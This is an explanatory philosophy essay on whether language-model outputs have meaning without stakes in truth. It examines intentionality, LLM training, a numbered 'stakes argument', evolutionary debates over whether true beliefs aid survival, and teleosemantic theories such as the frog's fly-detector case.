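# Whether the outputs of language models can be meaningful without living systems that have stakes in truth

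## What the question asks and how the argument runs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text after training on a very large collection of human writing. Philosophers disagree about whether the text means anything and, if it does, where the meaning comes from. According to one line of reasoning, the stakes argument, meaning depends on life. Truth matters to a living thing because false beliefs can kill it, and meaning depends on something mattering in this way. A language model loses nothing by being wrong, so its output has no meaning of its own. The premises come from biology, the theory of mental representation and the philosophy of language, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

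A forager about to take a bite might say, "This mushroom is safe to eat." A publisher might print the same sentence in a field guide, beside a photograph, and a language model might generate it in reply to a user who has uploaded a picture. In each case, someone who asks what the sentence means could be asking about several different things.

Sentence meaning is the meaning a sentence has under the conventions of its language. Anyone who reads English knows roughly what would make the mushroom sentence true (people who eat the mushroom do not fall ill), regardless of its source. Reference is the relation between a word or phrase and the thing it picks out, and it differs across the three cases. The forager's "this mushroom" refers to the one in her hand. In the guide, the phrase refers to the species shown in the photograph. In the model's reply, it refers to whatever the user photographed,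 if it refers to anything. With no picture and no earlier mention of a mushroom, it is hard to say what "this" would refer to.

Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to get across with a sentence. The forager may want to reassure a nervous companion, or to offer a bite. What a speaker means can differ from what the words mean. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, the philosopher Green gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" while drawing attention to a wolfhound. The neighbour is referring to the wolfhound, though the word "deerhound" refers to another breed. Whether a model intends anything is disputed. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models lack the intentions their outputs would need to have meaning.

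Content is what an internal state or a sentence represents, which determines what would make it accurate or inaccurate. The forager's belief about the mushroom is wrong if the mushroom is a death cap. The book has no internal states, but a model does. They are long lists of numbers that change as it processes text, and it is a further question whether any of them represent mushrooms or only patterns in the use of the word "mushroom". Understanding is a looser notion than any of these. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, drop the word because people agree so little on its definition. They write instead about semantic competence, which has an inferential side (working out that a poisonous mushroom is not safe to eat) and a referential side (picking the right mushroom out of a basket).

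A person can say something true without understanding it. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks, with an ear for its grammar but no idea of its meaning, and still say something true. Dust that settled by chance into the same letters would contain no words, on Green's account, because the process that arranged it was not sensitive to grammar. Green likens language models to the uncomprehending speaker because they are sensitive to grammatical structure. On this view, what they generate is language and carries its usual meaning, whether or not they understand it.

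### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which has no special connection to intending to act. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, set out the traditional view. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use the marks to communicate, so the marks have derived intentionality. On this view, the beliefs have original intentionality, which means they are about Napoleon without depending on anyone to use them that way.

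Dennett and Haugeland's entry describes a system much like a chatbot. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality. Suppose engineers put its contents into a computer and turn the index into a question-answering system. Naive users might think they were communicating with another person, but the system would still be a tool, and its answers would be about things only as a by-product of human practices. Dennett and Haugeland don't endorse this reasoning, which they find persuasive as a theme but "not really an argument".

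Another of their cases, about error, involves a vending machine built for the United States. A device in the machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Sometimes a metal slug triggers the same state, and the owner counts that as a mistake. If the machine is moved to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa was physically indistinguishable from an American quarter to such a machine, the quarter-balboa becomes the right coin and accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake. Nothing inside the device has changed, so what counts as a mistake depends on the people who design, own and use it.

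The forager's belief looks different because a death cap will poison her whatever anyone intends, and the belief is a mistake for her. Much of the appeal of the stakes argument comes from this contrast. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* builds the contrast into a definition, reserving "semantic intentionality" for states that are correct or incorrect "for the system itself". *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) draws a similar line, treating aboutness that outside users attribute to a system as merely derived.

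Perhaps nothing has original intentionality in the required sense. The approach that Dennett and Haugeland call most promising treats mental states as representations and holds that their aboutness is no more intrinsic than a map's. If that is right, an argument that requires specially original content counts against the forager as well as the model.

### How developers make a language model

Some of the premises concern what a model is like, and they are easy to misjudge without a rough idea of how models are trained. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Developers start with a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights, which are random at first. In pre-training, developers run the network over a body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments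 of words) long. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. It might continue the words "This mushroom is" like a field guide or like a fairy tale, depending on the text that came before. Millière and Buckner note that a model at this stage has no intrinsic preference for truthful language.

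Fine-tuning trains the base model to answer questions. Developers first train it on chosen pairs of prompts and good replies. They then commonly ask people to rank several replies to the same prompt, often with honesty among the criteria. They train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the first model towards replies that the second one scores highly. For mathematics and programming, van Duijn and colleagues also describe a more direct method, in which a checking program gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The difference matters for truth because a confident falsehood about a mushroom can fool a human judge, whereas a checker with access to the right answer compares the reply with it directly.

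Developers now connect many models to a program called a harness, which constructs the model's prompts, runs the searches or code that its output calls for, and feeds the results back in. Some models also process images. A model with these connections can retrieve a description of a species before it answers a question about the user's mushroom. But its weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so if the user falls ill, the model doesn't change unless developers later train it again.

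Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot represent anything else. Fine-tuning optimises a model for other things besides prediction, and the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. This objection blocks a quick argument against content in models, but it gives no positive reason to think they have any.

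### The argument in numbered form

In numbered form, the stakes argument runs as follows.

1. Truth matters to a living system because true beliefs aid its survival.
2. A state has content only if getting things right or wrong matters to the system that has it.
3. A text generator is indifferent to truth.
4. So its states have no content of their own.
5. An output is meaningful only if its producer has such content.
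6. So the outputs are meaningless.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Rosa Cao of Stanford University defended a claim close to it in December 2024 at the AIH Lab's workshop *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs* (2024). The abstract of the talk, *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, includes the slogan "meaning requires the possibility of things mattering". The reasoning is that a theory of meaning has to explain how a state can be wrong, rather than merely be one way and not another. An agent that can succeed or fail supplies the minimal standard such a theory needs.

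The claim that a model's states lack content (step 4) follows from premises 2 and 3, and the final conclusion follows from step 4 and premise 5. The derivation does not use premise 1. That premise describes a case in which truth plainly matters, which gives a reason to think that living things meet the condition in premise 2, but it does not show that only living things can meet it. An argument that meaning requires life would have to add that claim and defend it.

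"Getting things right or wrong" in premise 2 is also not quite the same as "truth" in premise 3. Pre-training penalises bad predictions about text, so a base model's states might be right or wrong about which word comes next, even if nothing in the process favours true sentences about mushrooms. Those states would then have content about text, but not about mushrooms. A defender can reply that a penalty in training doesn't mean that anything matters to the model. That may be correct, but it depends on what "mattering" means.

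Premise 5 is a claim about words, and it is implausible as stated, because the field guide is meaningful even though the printing press that produces it has no beliefs about mushrooms. The natural fix is to count the guide's author, rather than the press, as its producer. But a model can generate a sentence that nobody has written before, and that sentence has no author. A defender of premise 5 has to explain why lacking an author makes the sentence meaningless, given that its words and grammar are as much human products as those in the guide.

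If premise 5 is rejected, a weaker conclusion still follows. The model's states have no content of their own, but "This mushroom is safe to eat" keeps its English meaning, which is real and borrowed from people. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues for separating linguistic meaning from mental content. Linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists, so a system that fails the conditions for mental content may still produce meaningful words. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) credits models with much less, but it also treats their apparent competence as borrowed, calling it "an inheritance from the human authors" of the training text.

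Accounts on which a language model's output borrows its meaning disagree about the source. It could be the people who wrote the training text, or the whole community whose conventions fix what "safe" means. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes and rejects a traditional view on which the source could only be the designers, whose communicative purposes the output serves by proxy. That view looks weak when the output is a reply about a mushroom that no designer had ever thought of.

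The choice between the strong and the weak conclusion matters outside philosophy. Suppose the model's sentence is about a death cap. On the strong conclusion, the sentence is meaningless and so can't be false, and the only error is the user's in relying on it. On the weak conclusion, the sentence is simply false, as people normally assume when they complain that a chatbot got something wrong. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* goes further and advises developers to assess what a system's utterances mean without asking about the mechanism behind them. That seems sensible for testing a product, but it leaves open whether anything inside the model is about mushrooms.

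### Four senses of "stakes"

The argument is valid only if "matters" in premise 2 and "indifferent" in premise 3 refer to the same kind of stakes. Premise 1 must also be about that kind to support premise 2. At least four kinds of stakes appear in the literature, and the argument may succeed for one but fail for another.

A system has survival stakes if it can cease to exist by getting things wrong, as the forager and a bacterium can. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), in a passage about consciousness, argues that something is truly at stake for systems with a physical investment in their own continued existence, but not for purely computational processes. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise traces norms to an agent's need to maintain its own organisation. Premise 1 is most natural when stakes are understood this way, and premise 3 is easy to grant because a false answer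 does not by itself end a model's existence. Premise 2 is then harder to defend. Believing that Napoleon was exiled to Elba rarely affects anyone's survival, so the premise cannot require every belief to do so. It has to require instead that the believer be something that can cease to exist through error. A defender of the premise must then explain how this general vulnerability makes a particular belief about Napoleon rather than Nelson.

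A selected function is the effect for which natural selection, learning or training kept a trait or state. Under teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain a state's content by its selected function, premise 2 becomes the more precise claim that a state has content only if some such process selected it, or the mechanism that produces it, for a suitable job. The individual need not have anything at risk on any given occasion. Premise 3 then becomes a factual claim about training, and a much more doubtful one, since rewards for honest or checkable answers might select for accuracy. Millière and Buckner, in their 2024 survey, report a proposal that fine-tuning on human feedback gives even text-only models functions that involve the world. The argument then no longer depends on life, unless its defender can show that functions acquired in training belong to the developers, as the coin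 detector's function belongs to its owners. The argument is probably weakest against language models on this reading.

Cao asks in the abstract whether models care about the consequences of their inputs and outputs, and whether they are agents with interests in their own right. Caring is different from having one's survival at stake, since a forager in despair, who does not care whether she lives, can still say that the mushroom is safe and mean it. So if premise 2 is about caring, it cannot require the speaker to care about each thing she says. The premise may also be circular on this reading, because one apparently has to represent the mushroom already to care whether it is safe, and then caring cannot be what gives the representation its content. Enactive theorists, who explain mind through the activity of living bodies, can reply by appealing to sense-making, in which a living system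 treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own continued existence. This more basic kind of concern may not presuppose representation, but it brings the argument back to survival.

Accountability is being open to correction, blame or loss of standing for what one has said. In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Roy (2026) argues that social sanction, legal penalty and damage to reputation presuppose a continuous agent whose future can get worse because of what it says. Roy writes that with a language model "there is no such locus" (quoted in MIT News). An author who recommends a poisonous mushroom loses readers and may be sued. The company behind a chatbot that does the same may also be sued, but on Roy's view the model itself has nothing to lose.

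Premise 2 looks false if it requires accountability, at least to anyone who does not think that all thought depends on social norms. A forager alone in a forest, answerable to nobody, still has beliefs about the mushroom in her hand. Accountability bears more directly on what a speaker does with a sentence. It could support the claim that when a model outputs "This mushroom is safe to eat", it is not making an assertion as a forager would be if she said the same to a companion. One could accept this and still hold that the model's sentence is meaningful, and even that some state inside the model is about the mushroom.

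## Whether true beliefs help living things survive

The first premise of the stakes argument is that true beliefs help living things survive. For example, a forager who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one may die. The premise needs a defence even if such cases make it seem obvious. Natural selection acts on what an animal does, and a false belief can also lead an animal to do what helps it survive. A defender of the premise has to explain why true beliefs would help, and how often.

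### Truth as what makes actions succeed

One explanation comes from success semantics, a theory of content on which a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on it succeed. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927. He suggested that if a chicken's behaviour towards some caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, we might call that behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes how J. T. Whyte later extended the idea to every belief. On Whyte's version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that when the belief and a desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

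Suppose the forager wants a meal that won't make her ill, and some state of her brain leads her to eat the mushroom. Eating it fulfils her desire only if the mushroom is safe, so the state is a belief that the mushroom is safe. If this is what makes the state that belief, it is no accident that true beliefs tend to lead to successful actions.

Whyte's use of the word "guarantees" raises two problems. The first is that an action usually depends on several beliefs, so an action based on a true belief may still fail because another belief is false. Defenders answer that each belief contributes to many different actions, so one can work out the content of all the beliefs together, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The second problem, unexpected obstacles, is harder to deal with. Someone may be right about which kitchen cupboard holds the cookies and still get none because its door is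 locked. Whyte supposes that she also falsely believed nothing was in her way. Nanay replies that people often act without any such belief. If one defines it as whatever extra belief would guarantee success, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

Nanay therefore restricts the theory to the simple states that immediately guide action. This is close to Ramsey's own position, which excluded beliefs expressed in words. González de Prado Salas argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that the revised versions still have problems.

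These objections need not defeat Premise 1, because it requires only that true beliefs make success more likely. A more worrying problem is that success does not always help survival. A true belief about where a cliff edge is helps someone who wants to jump as much as someone who wants to keep away. Success semantics connects truth with fulfilling desires, so it connects truth with survival only if living things mostly want what keeps them alive.

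Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, has a similar view of what beliefs are for. Each desire has its own result to bring about, such as getting food. Beliefs help the active desire select an action that will satisfy it, and they can do this only by carrying information about the surroundings. True beliefs are therefore usually valuable as a means to satisfying desires. Papineau rejects the stronger view that there is always something wrong with a false belief, whatever its effects. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about cures, but he considers this an ordinary moral duty. It doesn't require a special norm of truth, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't require a special norm of driving.

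In one of Papineau's cases, John has an untreatable cancer but feels well and doesn't take the test for it. His false belief that he is healthy saves him distress. If the belief makes no practical difference to anyone, Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong. Most of us would still call the belief unjustified, but Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the best one, which gives a player no reason to make the move if nothing of value depends on winning.

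On this view, truth matters to the forager because her meals and her life matter. Premise 1 requires only that, so she doesn't have to value truth for its own sake. But if a falsehood would serve her just as well, the view gives her no reason to prefer the truth.

### False alarms

Selection can favour frequent error when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. Suppose a deer hears a rustle that might be a predator. If it stays and the predator is real, it loses 100 units of fitness (roughly, its prospects of surviving and reproducing). If it runs and nothing is there, it loses 1. Let *p* be the chance of a predator. The average loss is 100*p* from staying and 1 − *p* from running, so running is better when 100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101.

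If two in every hundred rustles come from predators, a deer that always runs loses 98 units to false alarms, while a deer that always stays loses 200 units to predators. The deer that always runs does better, even though no predator is there 98 times out of 100.

The exact figures matter little. The model in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* also includes the energy that animals use to flee real predators, but giving this a value of 1 would move the deer's threshold only to 1/100. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains anxiety, pain and vomiting in the same way. These responses often occur when there is no danger, because an unnecessary response does little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be catastrophic.

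The deer may run while correctly believing that it is probably safe, so running doesn't prove that its beliefs are false. Similarly, a person who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds may correctly believe that a fire is unlikely, but leave because being caught in one would be much worse than standing outside for ten minutes. The deer also benefits from judging the odds accurately, because if it mistook a 2 per cent chance of danger for a 0.5 per cent chance, it would stay when it ought to run.

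This defence assumes that the animal has an estimate of the danger that is separate from its readiness to act. That is doubtful for the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* uses as its main example. The jellyfish receives ambiguous touch cues and escapes by swimming rapidly. If a single state both registers the touch and sets off the swimming, one could interpret that state as meaning that a predator is present, which is usually false, or that the chance of a predator is above some threshold, which may usually be true. One could also interpret it as a command to swim, which is neither true nor false. The jellyfish behaves the same way in each case, so there may be no fact about whether it is mistaken or just cautious.

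Information about predators is still valuable to the jellyfish. In the model, an animal's bias (its readiness to respond to a cue of a given strength) is separate from its discrimination (its ability to tell dangerous things from harmless ones). A deer with perfect discrimination would avoid all 98 false alarms without taking any more risk. Nesse likewise notes that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. So selection can favour both a strong bias and more accurate senses.

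A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls an example from Christopher Peacocke that looks more like real misperception. A prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives more often as a result. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and fled sooner would be just as safe, and it wouldn't misjudge a jump across a stream. The distortion is harmless only if the animal uses its sense of distance for little besides escaping predators. In another paper, Nanay defends an intermediate position, that selection favours correctness in some representations, those that directly guide action. Peacocke's animal is a difficult case for this view, at least if its needs are simple enough.

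### Useful falsehoods

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich questions whether truth is worth having. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. He would have lived if he had believed that it left at 8:45. Stich also makes a more general argument. Truth depends on reference, so we can define many properties similar to truth by replacing reference with slightly different relations. Under one of these relations, Harry's thought of 8:45 might stand for 7:45, and the belief that would have saved him would then have a property much like truth, though it is false. Stich asks why we should want true beliefs when beliefs with one of these other properties might serve us better.

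The example is weaker than it looks. The false belief would have saved Harry only because he lacked a more important true one, that the plane would crash. He also could not have followed a general policy of holding helpful false beliefs, since he would have needed to know about the crash to identify them. Selection acts on ways of forming beliefs over many occasions, so one lucky mistake makes little difference. Still, the false-alarm calculation suggests that selection need not favour the most reliable way of forming beliefs. Feldman agrees on this point, though he rejects some of Stich's criticisms for relying on unsubstantiated readings of psychological experiments.

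Some false beliefs may systematically help living things survive. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett distinguish false beliefs caused by a breakdown in the belief-forming system from those it produces when working normally. They argue that some of the second kind, positive illusions such as an inflated view of one's abilities or prospects, are adaptive in themselves. If they are right, premise 1 can't be true of every belief. But the exception is limited. Even if overrating her chances makes a runner train harder, she still needs true beliefs about the date of the race and the way to the track.

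### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues make a much broader claim, called the interface theory, that perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful without resembling anything in the machine. Mark and colleagues (2010), including Hoffman, argue that such an interface saves time and energy by hiding the world's complexity.

Their case relies on the fact that more of a resource is often not better. An animal dies of thirst with too little water and drowns in too much. If it can perceive only a few categories, it may do best to see very small and very large amounts as alike, since both are bad for it. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs the model with a resource that is most valuable at a moderate level. The best strategy that preserves the order of the levels earns an average payoff of 0.48, and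 the best interface strategy earns 0.67.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, prove a mathematical version of the claim. They compare two strategies an animal could use to choose between sensory signals. In both, the animal knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each signal, and how much each state is worth to it. With the "Truth" strategy, it works out the most probable state behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state is worth more. With the "Fitness-only" strategy, it averages the value of all the states that could be behind each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the higher average.

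In their example, an animal has to choose between two signals, each of which could come from any of three foods.

| Food | Benefit | Probability given signal A | Probability given signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth animal treats signal A as food 2, which has a benefit of 4, and signal B as food 3, which has a benefit of 3. It therefore chooses A, whose average benefit is 5. The Fitness-only animal notices that B has a much better chance of being the very nourishing food 1, so it chooses B, whose average benefit is 6.6. Over many generations, the Fitness-only animal's descendants would replace those of the Truth animal.

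Prakash and colleagues conclude that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sensory states. The bound is 1/3 with four sensory states and 98 per cent with 101. Their proof assumes that the value of a state of the world has no particular relation to how common it is. They then estimate how often the two strategies would favour the same signal, treating their choices as unrelated. But both strategies use the same probabilities and values, so they give nearly the same answer when each signal leaves little doubt about its cause.

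A more basic problem is that the Fitness-only animal needs a great deal of accurate information about the world. It has to know how common each food is and which signals each food produces. It beats the Truth animal because it uses all of this information, while the Truth animal keeps one best guess and discards the rest. Prakash and colleagues say they put both strategies in this framework to compare them, and they take the result to support abandoning the idea that perception infers states of the objective world. But an animal's success from making such inferences more fully can't be evidence against that idea.

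One could also say that the winning animal accurately perceives what is good for it. Martínez notes that one can doubt whether animals track objective facts and still accept that they track facts about usefulness. Hoffman replies, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that perceptions don't accurately represent fitness either and need only be good enough to outdo competitors. That may be true in nature, but the Fitness-only animal in the theorem calculates its average payoffs exactly.

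Critics also dispute what "truth" means in these models. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can be truthful about relations and that selection should favour this. Hoffman and colleagues respond to the charge of attacking a straw man in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, saying that their simulations covered every possible definition of veridical perception.

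The most damaging replies keep Hoffman's kind of model but give the animal a more complex task. Martínez bases one on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. In the model, a weak odour is best on dark trees and a strong one is best on light trees, so a sense of smell that sorted odours only into good and bad would be wrong for one kind of tree. The beetle does best if its sense of smell ranks odours by strength and a later stage combines this ranking with bark colour. This strategy scores 0.66, against 0.44 for the best interface strategy. The advantage disappears when the best odours for the two kinds of tree are close in strength.

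In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which 1,000 agents saw eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green. They counted an agent's perception as veridical if all the amounts it saw as one colour were smaller than all the amounts it saw as the other. Veridical perception became the most common strategy in only 8 per cent of runs when there was a single task, much as Hoffman would predict, but in 97 per cent when there were 2,000 tasks, each with its own payoffs. With only two tasks, it became the most common strategy in 100 per cent of runs if their payoffs were very different.

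These results depend on the agents seeing the resource the same way whatever they are doing. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to visual illusions, which persist even after people learn that they are illusions, but they acknowledge that the issue is controversial. Their standard for veridical perception is also low, since an agent that sees only "less" and "more" can meet it. The simulations support the view that animals with varied needs perceive some of the world's real structure, which is all that premise 1 requires of perception. Berke and colleagues allow that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles.

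### Beliefs remote from survival

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in the early 1990s that evolution gives people who don't believe in God a reason to distrust their minds. Selection depends only on whether behaviour is adaptive, and many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same behaviour. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who wants to pet tigers and believes that the best way to pet one is to run away from it. Paul survives as well as someone who fears tigers. If false beliefs can aid survival as well as true ones, Plantinga reasons, the probability that unguided evolution produced reliable minds is low or unknown. Anyone who accepts unguided evolution then has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including their belief in unguided evolution.

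Paul's false beliefs help him only with tigers. If he also runs from the dog he wants to pet and the child he wants to comfort, his life will go badly, and a mind that needed a different useful false belief for every situation would be hard to evolve. Whyte's version of success semantics suggests a further reply. It holds that a basic desire is, roughly, a desire for whatever outcome both ends it and reinforces the behaviour that led to that outcome. Paul's desire ends when he is far from the tiger, so on this account he wants safety and is right that running away will achieve it. Plantinga can reject this theory of content, but he then needs another that gives Paul's beliefs and desires the strange contents they have in the story.

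Neither reply does much to defend beliefs that rarely guide action, such as the theory of evolution. Critics raise a similar difficulty for Hoffman, objecting that his argument relies on the same observations of organisms that it puts in doubt. Hoffman answers in *There will never be a theory of everything* that scientific theories are provisional models that prepare the way for deeper ones. This may save him from contradiction, but it makes his conclusion about perception provisional too.

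Some errors, such as one about the distance to a far-off galaxy, have no effect on whether anyone lives to have children. Papineau's examples are errors about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria and the number of blades of grass on his lawn. He argues that people follow the evidence even on such matters because evolution gave them a general habit of doing so. Beliefs that followed our wishes would be poor guides to action, so the habit had to be automatic, like the way we blink when something moves quickly towards the eye, even if we know it will do no harm.

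The habit explains why astronomers respond to evidence at all, but being right about galaxies also takes telescopes, tested predictions and other astronomers looking for mistakes. Trust in astronomy therefore has to rest largely on the field's own record.

Pure mathematics is an even harder case for success semantics. A mathematical truth holds under all conditions, so the conditions under which an action succeeds can't distinguish the belief that 7 + 5 = 12 from the belief that there are infinitely many primes. Mistakes in arithmetic can do harm, as when a forager miscounts the people she has to feed, but a false belief about how many primes there are wouldn't affect whether she gathers enough food.

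The defensible version of premise 1 is therefore a claim about ways of forming beliefs. If a living thing uses the same information for several purposes, more accurate ways of tracking the relevant features of its surroundings usually help it survive more than less accurate ways that take about the same resources. This claim allows for positive illusions, false alarms and beliefs about Assyrian kings. It is also weaker than the stakes argument's slogan that false beliefs can kill. Most false beliefs can't kill, and a theory that uses survival to explain what beliefs are about has to show how a generally accurate way of forming beliefs makes a particular belief about a galaxy.

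## How biological function is said to give a state its content

A belief about a distant galaxy can be false even if the error never harms anyone. Many philosophers think a state must be capable of error to have content. A state that was accurate whatever happened would rule nothing out, so it would represent nothing. Necessary truths are a partial exception. The belief that 7 + 5 = 12 can't be false, but someone who can form it can also mistakenly believe that 7 + 5 = 13.

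A theory of content has to explain how a state can be wrong without assuming that the state already means something. Teleosemantics appeals to functions because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

A simpler proposal, that a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who has a brain state that cats usually cause. One day a small fox causes it. We would say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat, but under this proposal the state represents "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right. Any other apparent mistake would widen the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

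A state does not always represent its most common cause. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) supposes that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. If the most common cause fixed the meaning, the call would mean "cloud" or "aeroplane" instead of "eagle". Another option is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as clear daylight. But a person may mistake a fox for a cat in daylight too, and if "good" conditions are defined as those in which only cats cause the state that represents cats, the theory assumes what it was meant to explain.

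Fred Dretske, who based an influential theory on correlation, defined "indicating" so that a state can't indicate something that isn't so. In 1986 he proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so we can call it wrong. But the gauge, like the coin detector in the vending machine, gets its function from people. To explain original intentionality, Dretske needed functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions, and natural selection seems to provide them.

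### Producers and consumers

Most defenders of teleosemantics hold a historical account, on which a thing's function is what it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because the damage doesn't change its history. A part may even fail to perform its function nearly every time. Papineau's example is sperm, almost all of which die without fertilising an egg.

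The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses functions of this kind to explain signs. On her theory, a sign passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Beavers still respond this way because diving helped earlier beavers escape from predators. On this theory, the splash means whatever had to be true for diving to have that effect. There had to be danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger here now. If a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping the water when there is no danger, the splash is false.

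Signs usually belong to a system in which a rule matches differences between signs to differences in the world. In the honeybee's dance, the direction and length of the run match the direction and distance of nectar. The rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements. Papineau's general formulation is that if a consumer whose function is to achieve some end *E* responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*, then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* will achieve *E*. In an animal with desires, *E* is whatever the active desire aims at. This resembles success semantics, except that Papineau explains what a desire aims at by the effect for which selection or learning favoured it.

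The theory can account for false alarms. Even if most eagle calls are false, a monkey benefits from looking up only when an eagle is there, so the call still means "eagle". The theory also implies that a false belief can fail to perform its function even if it saves the believer's life. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that it wrongly believes has water, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but the belief did not perform its function of guiding the monkey to water in the stream.

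### What the frog's state represents

Frogs snap at flies and at other small, dark, moving things, such as a pellet flicked past them. A state of the frog's visual system triggers the snap. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if that state represents flies or food, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, the frog is right, even though it gets no food.

Millikan's theory gives the content "frog food". The consumer of the state is the frog's prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. In the past it did so only when there was food in front of the frog, so the state misrepresents the pellet. One objection is that snapping also did ancestral frogs no good if the fly carried a disease, or if a crow was standing by to eat the frog, so the content should be "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no information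 about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing states that match them. This seems reasonable, but it means the content depends on what the frog can detect as well as on what benefits it.

Papineau says the content of the frog's state is "flying insect". He agrees with Millikan that content depends on a state's effects, but asks why we should stop at any particular effect, since catching an insect is useless to a frog that can't swallow and digest it. He looks for the specific function of the prey-catching system, which is the most immediate effect that it has the job of producing. If the frog catches the insect and its stomach then fails, the prey-catching system has still done its job. Papineau had earlier argued that the frog's state has no determinate content, and changed his mind because of this idea, which he took from the philosopher Karen Neander.

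Neander herself gives a different answer, that the frog's visual state represents "something small, dark and moving". She argues that selection can favour only the sensitivities that animals have, and the frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. It also responds to the light that reaches the eye, but selection favoured that response only as a means of responding to the object. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes, however. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

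Dretske thought that in simple cases there might be no determinate answer about what a state represents. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. They have made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. They die on either description, so their death doesn't settle whether they have misrepresented anything. Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. By this standard, a frog with a single inborn way of detecting flies would not determinately represent them. He later seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general.

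The answers conflict because a long chain of causes connects the dark speck to the frog's descendants, and selection favoured the whole chain. Similarly, Neander imagines a change in antelopes' haemoglobin that lets their blood take up more oxygen, which lets them graze on higher ground, where richer pasture makes them healthier. All these effects help to explain why the change spread, so each theorist needs a rule beyond the history of selection for choosing one of them as its function.

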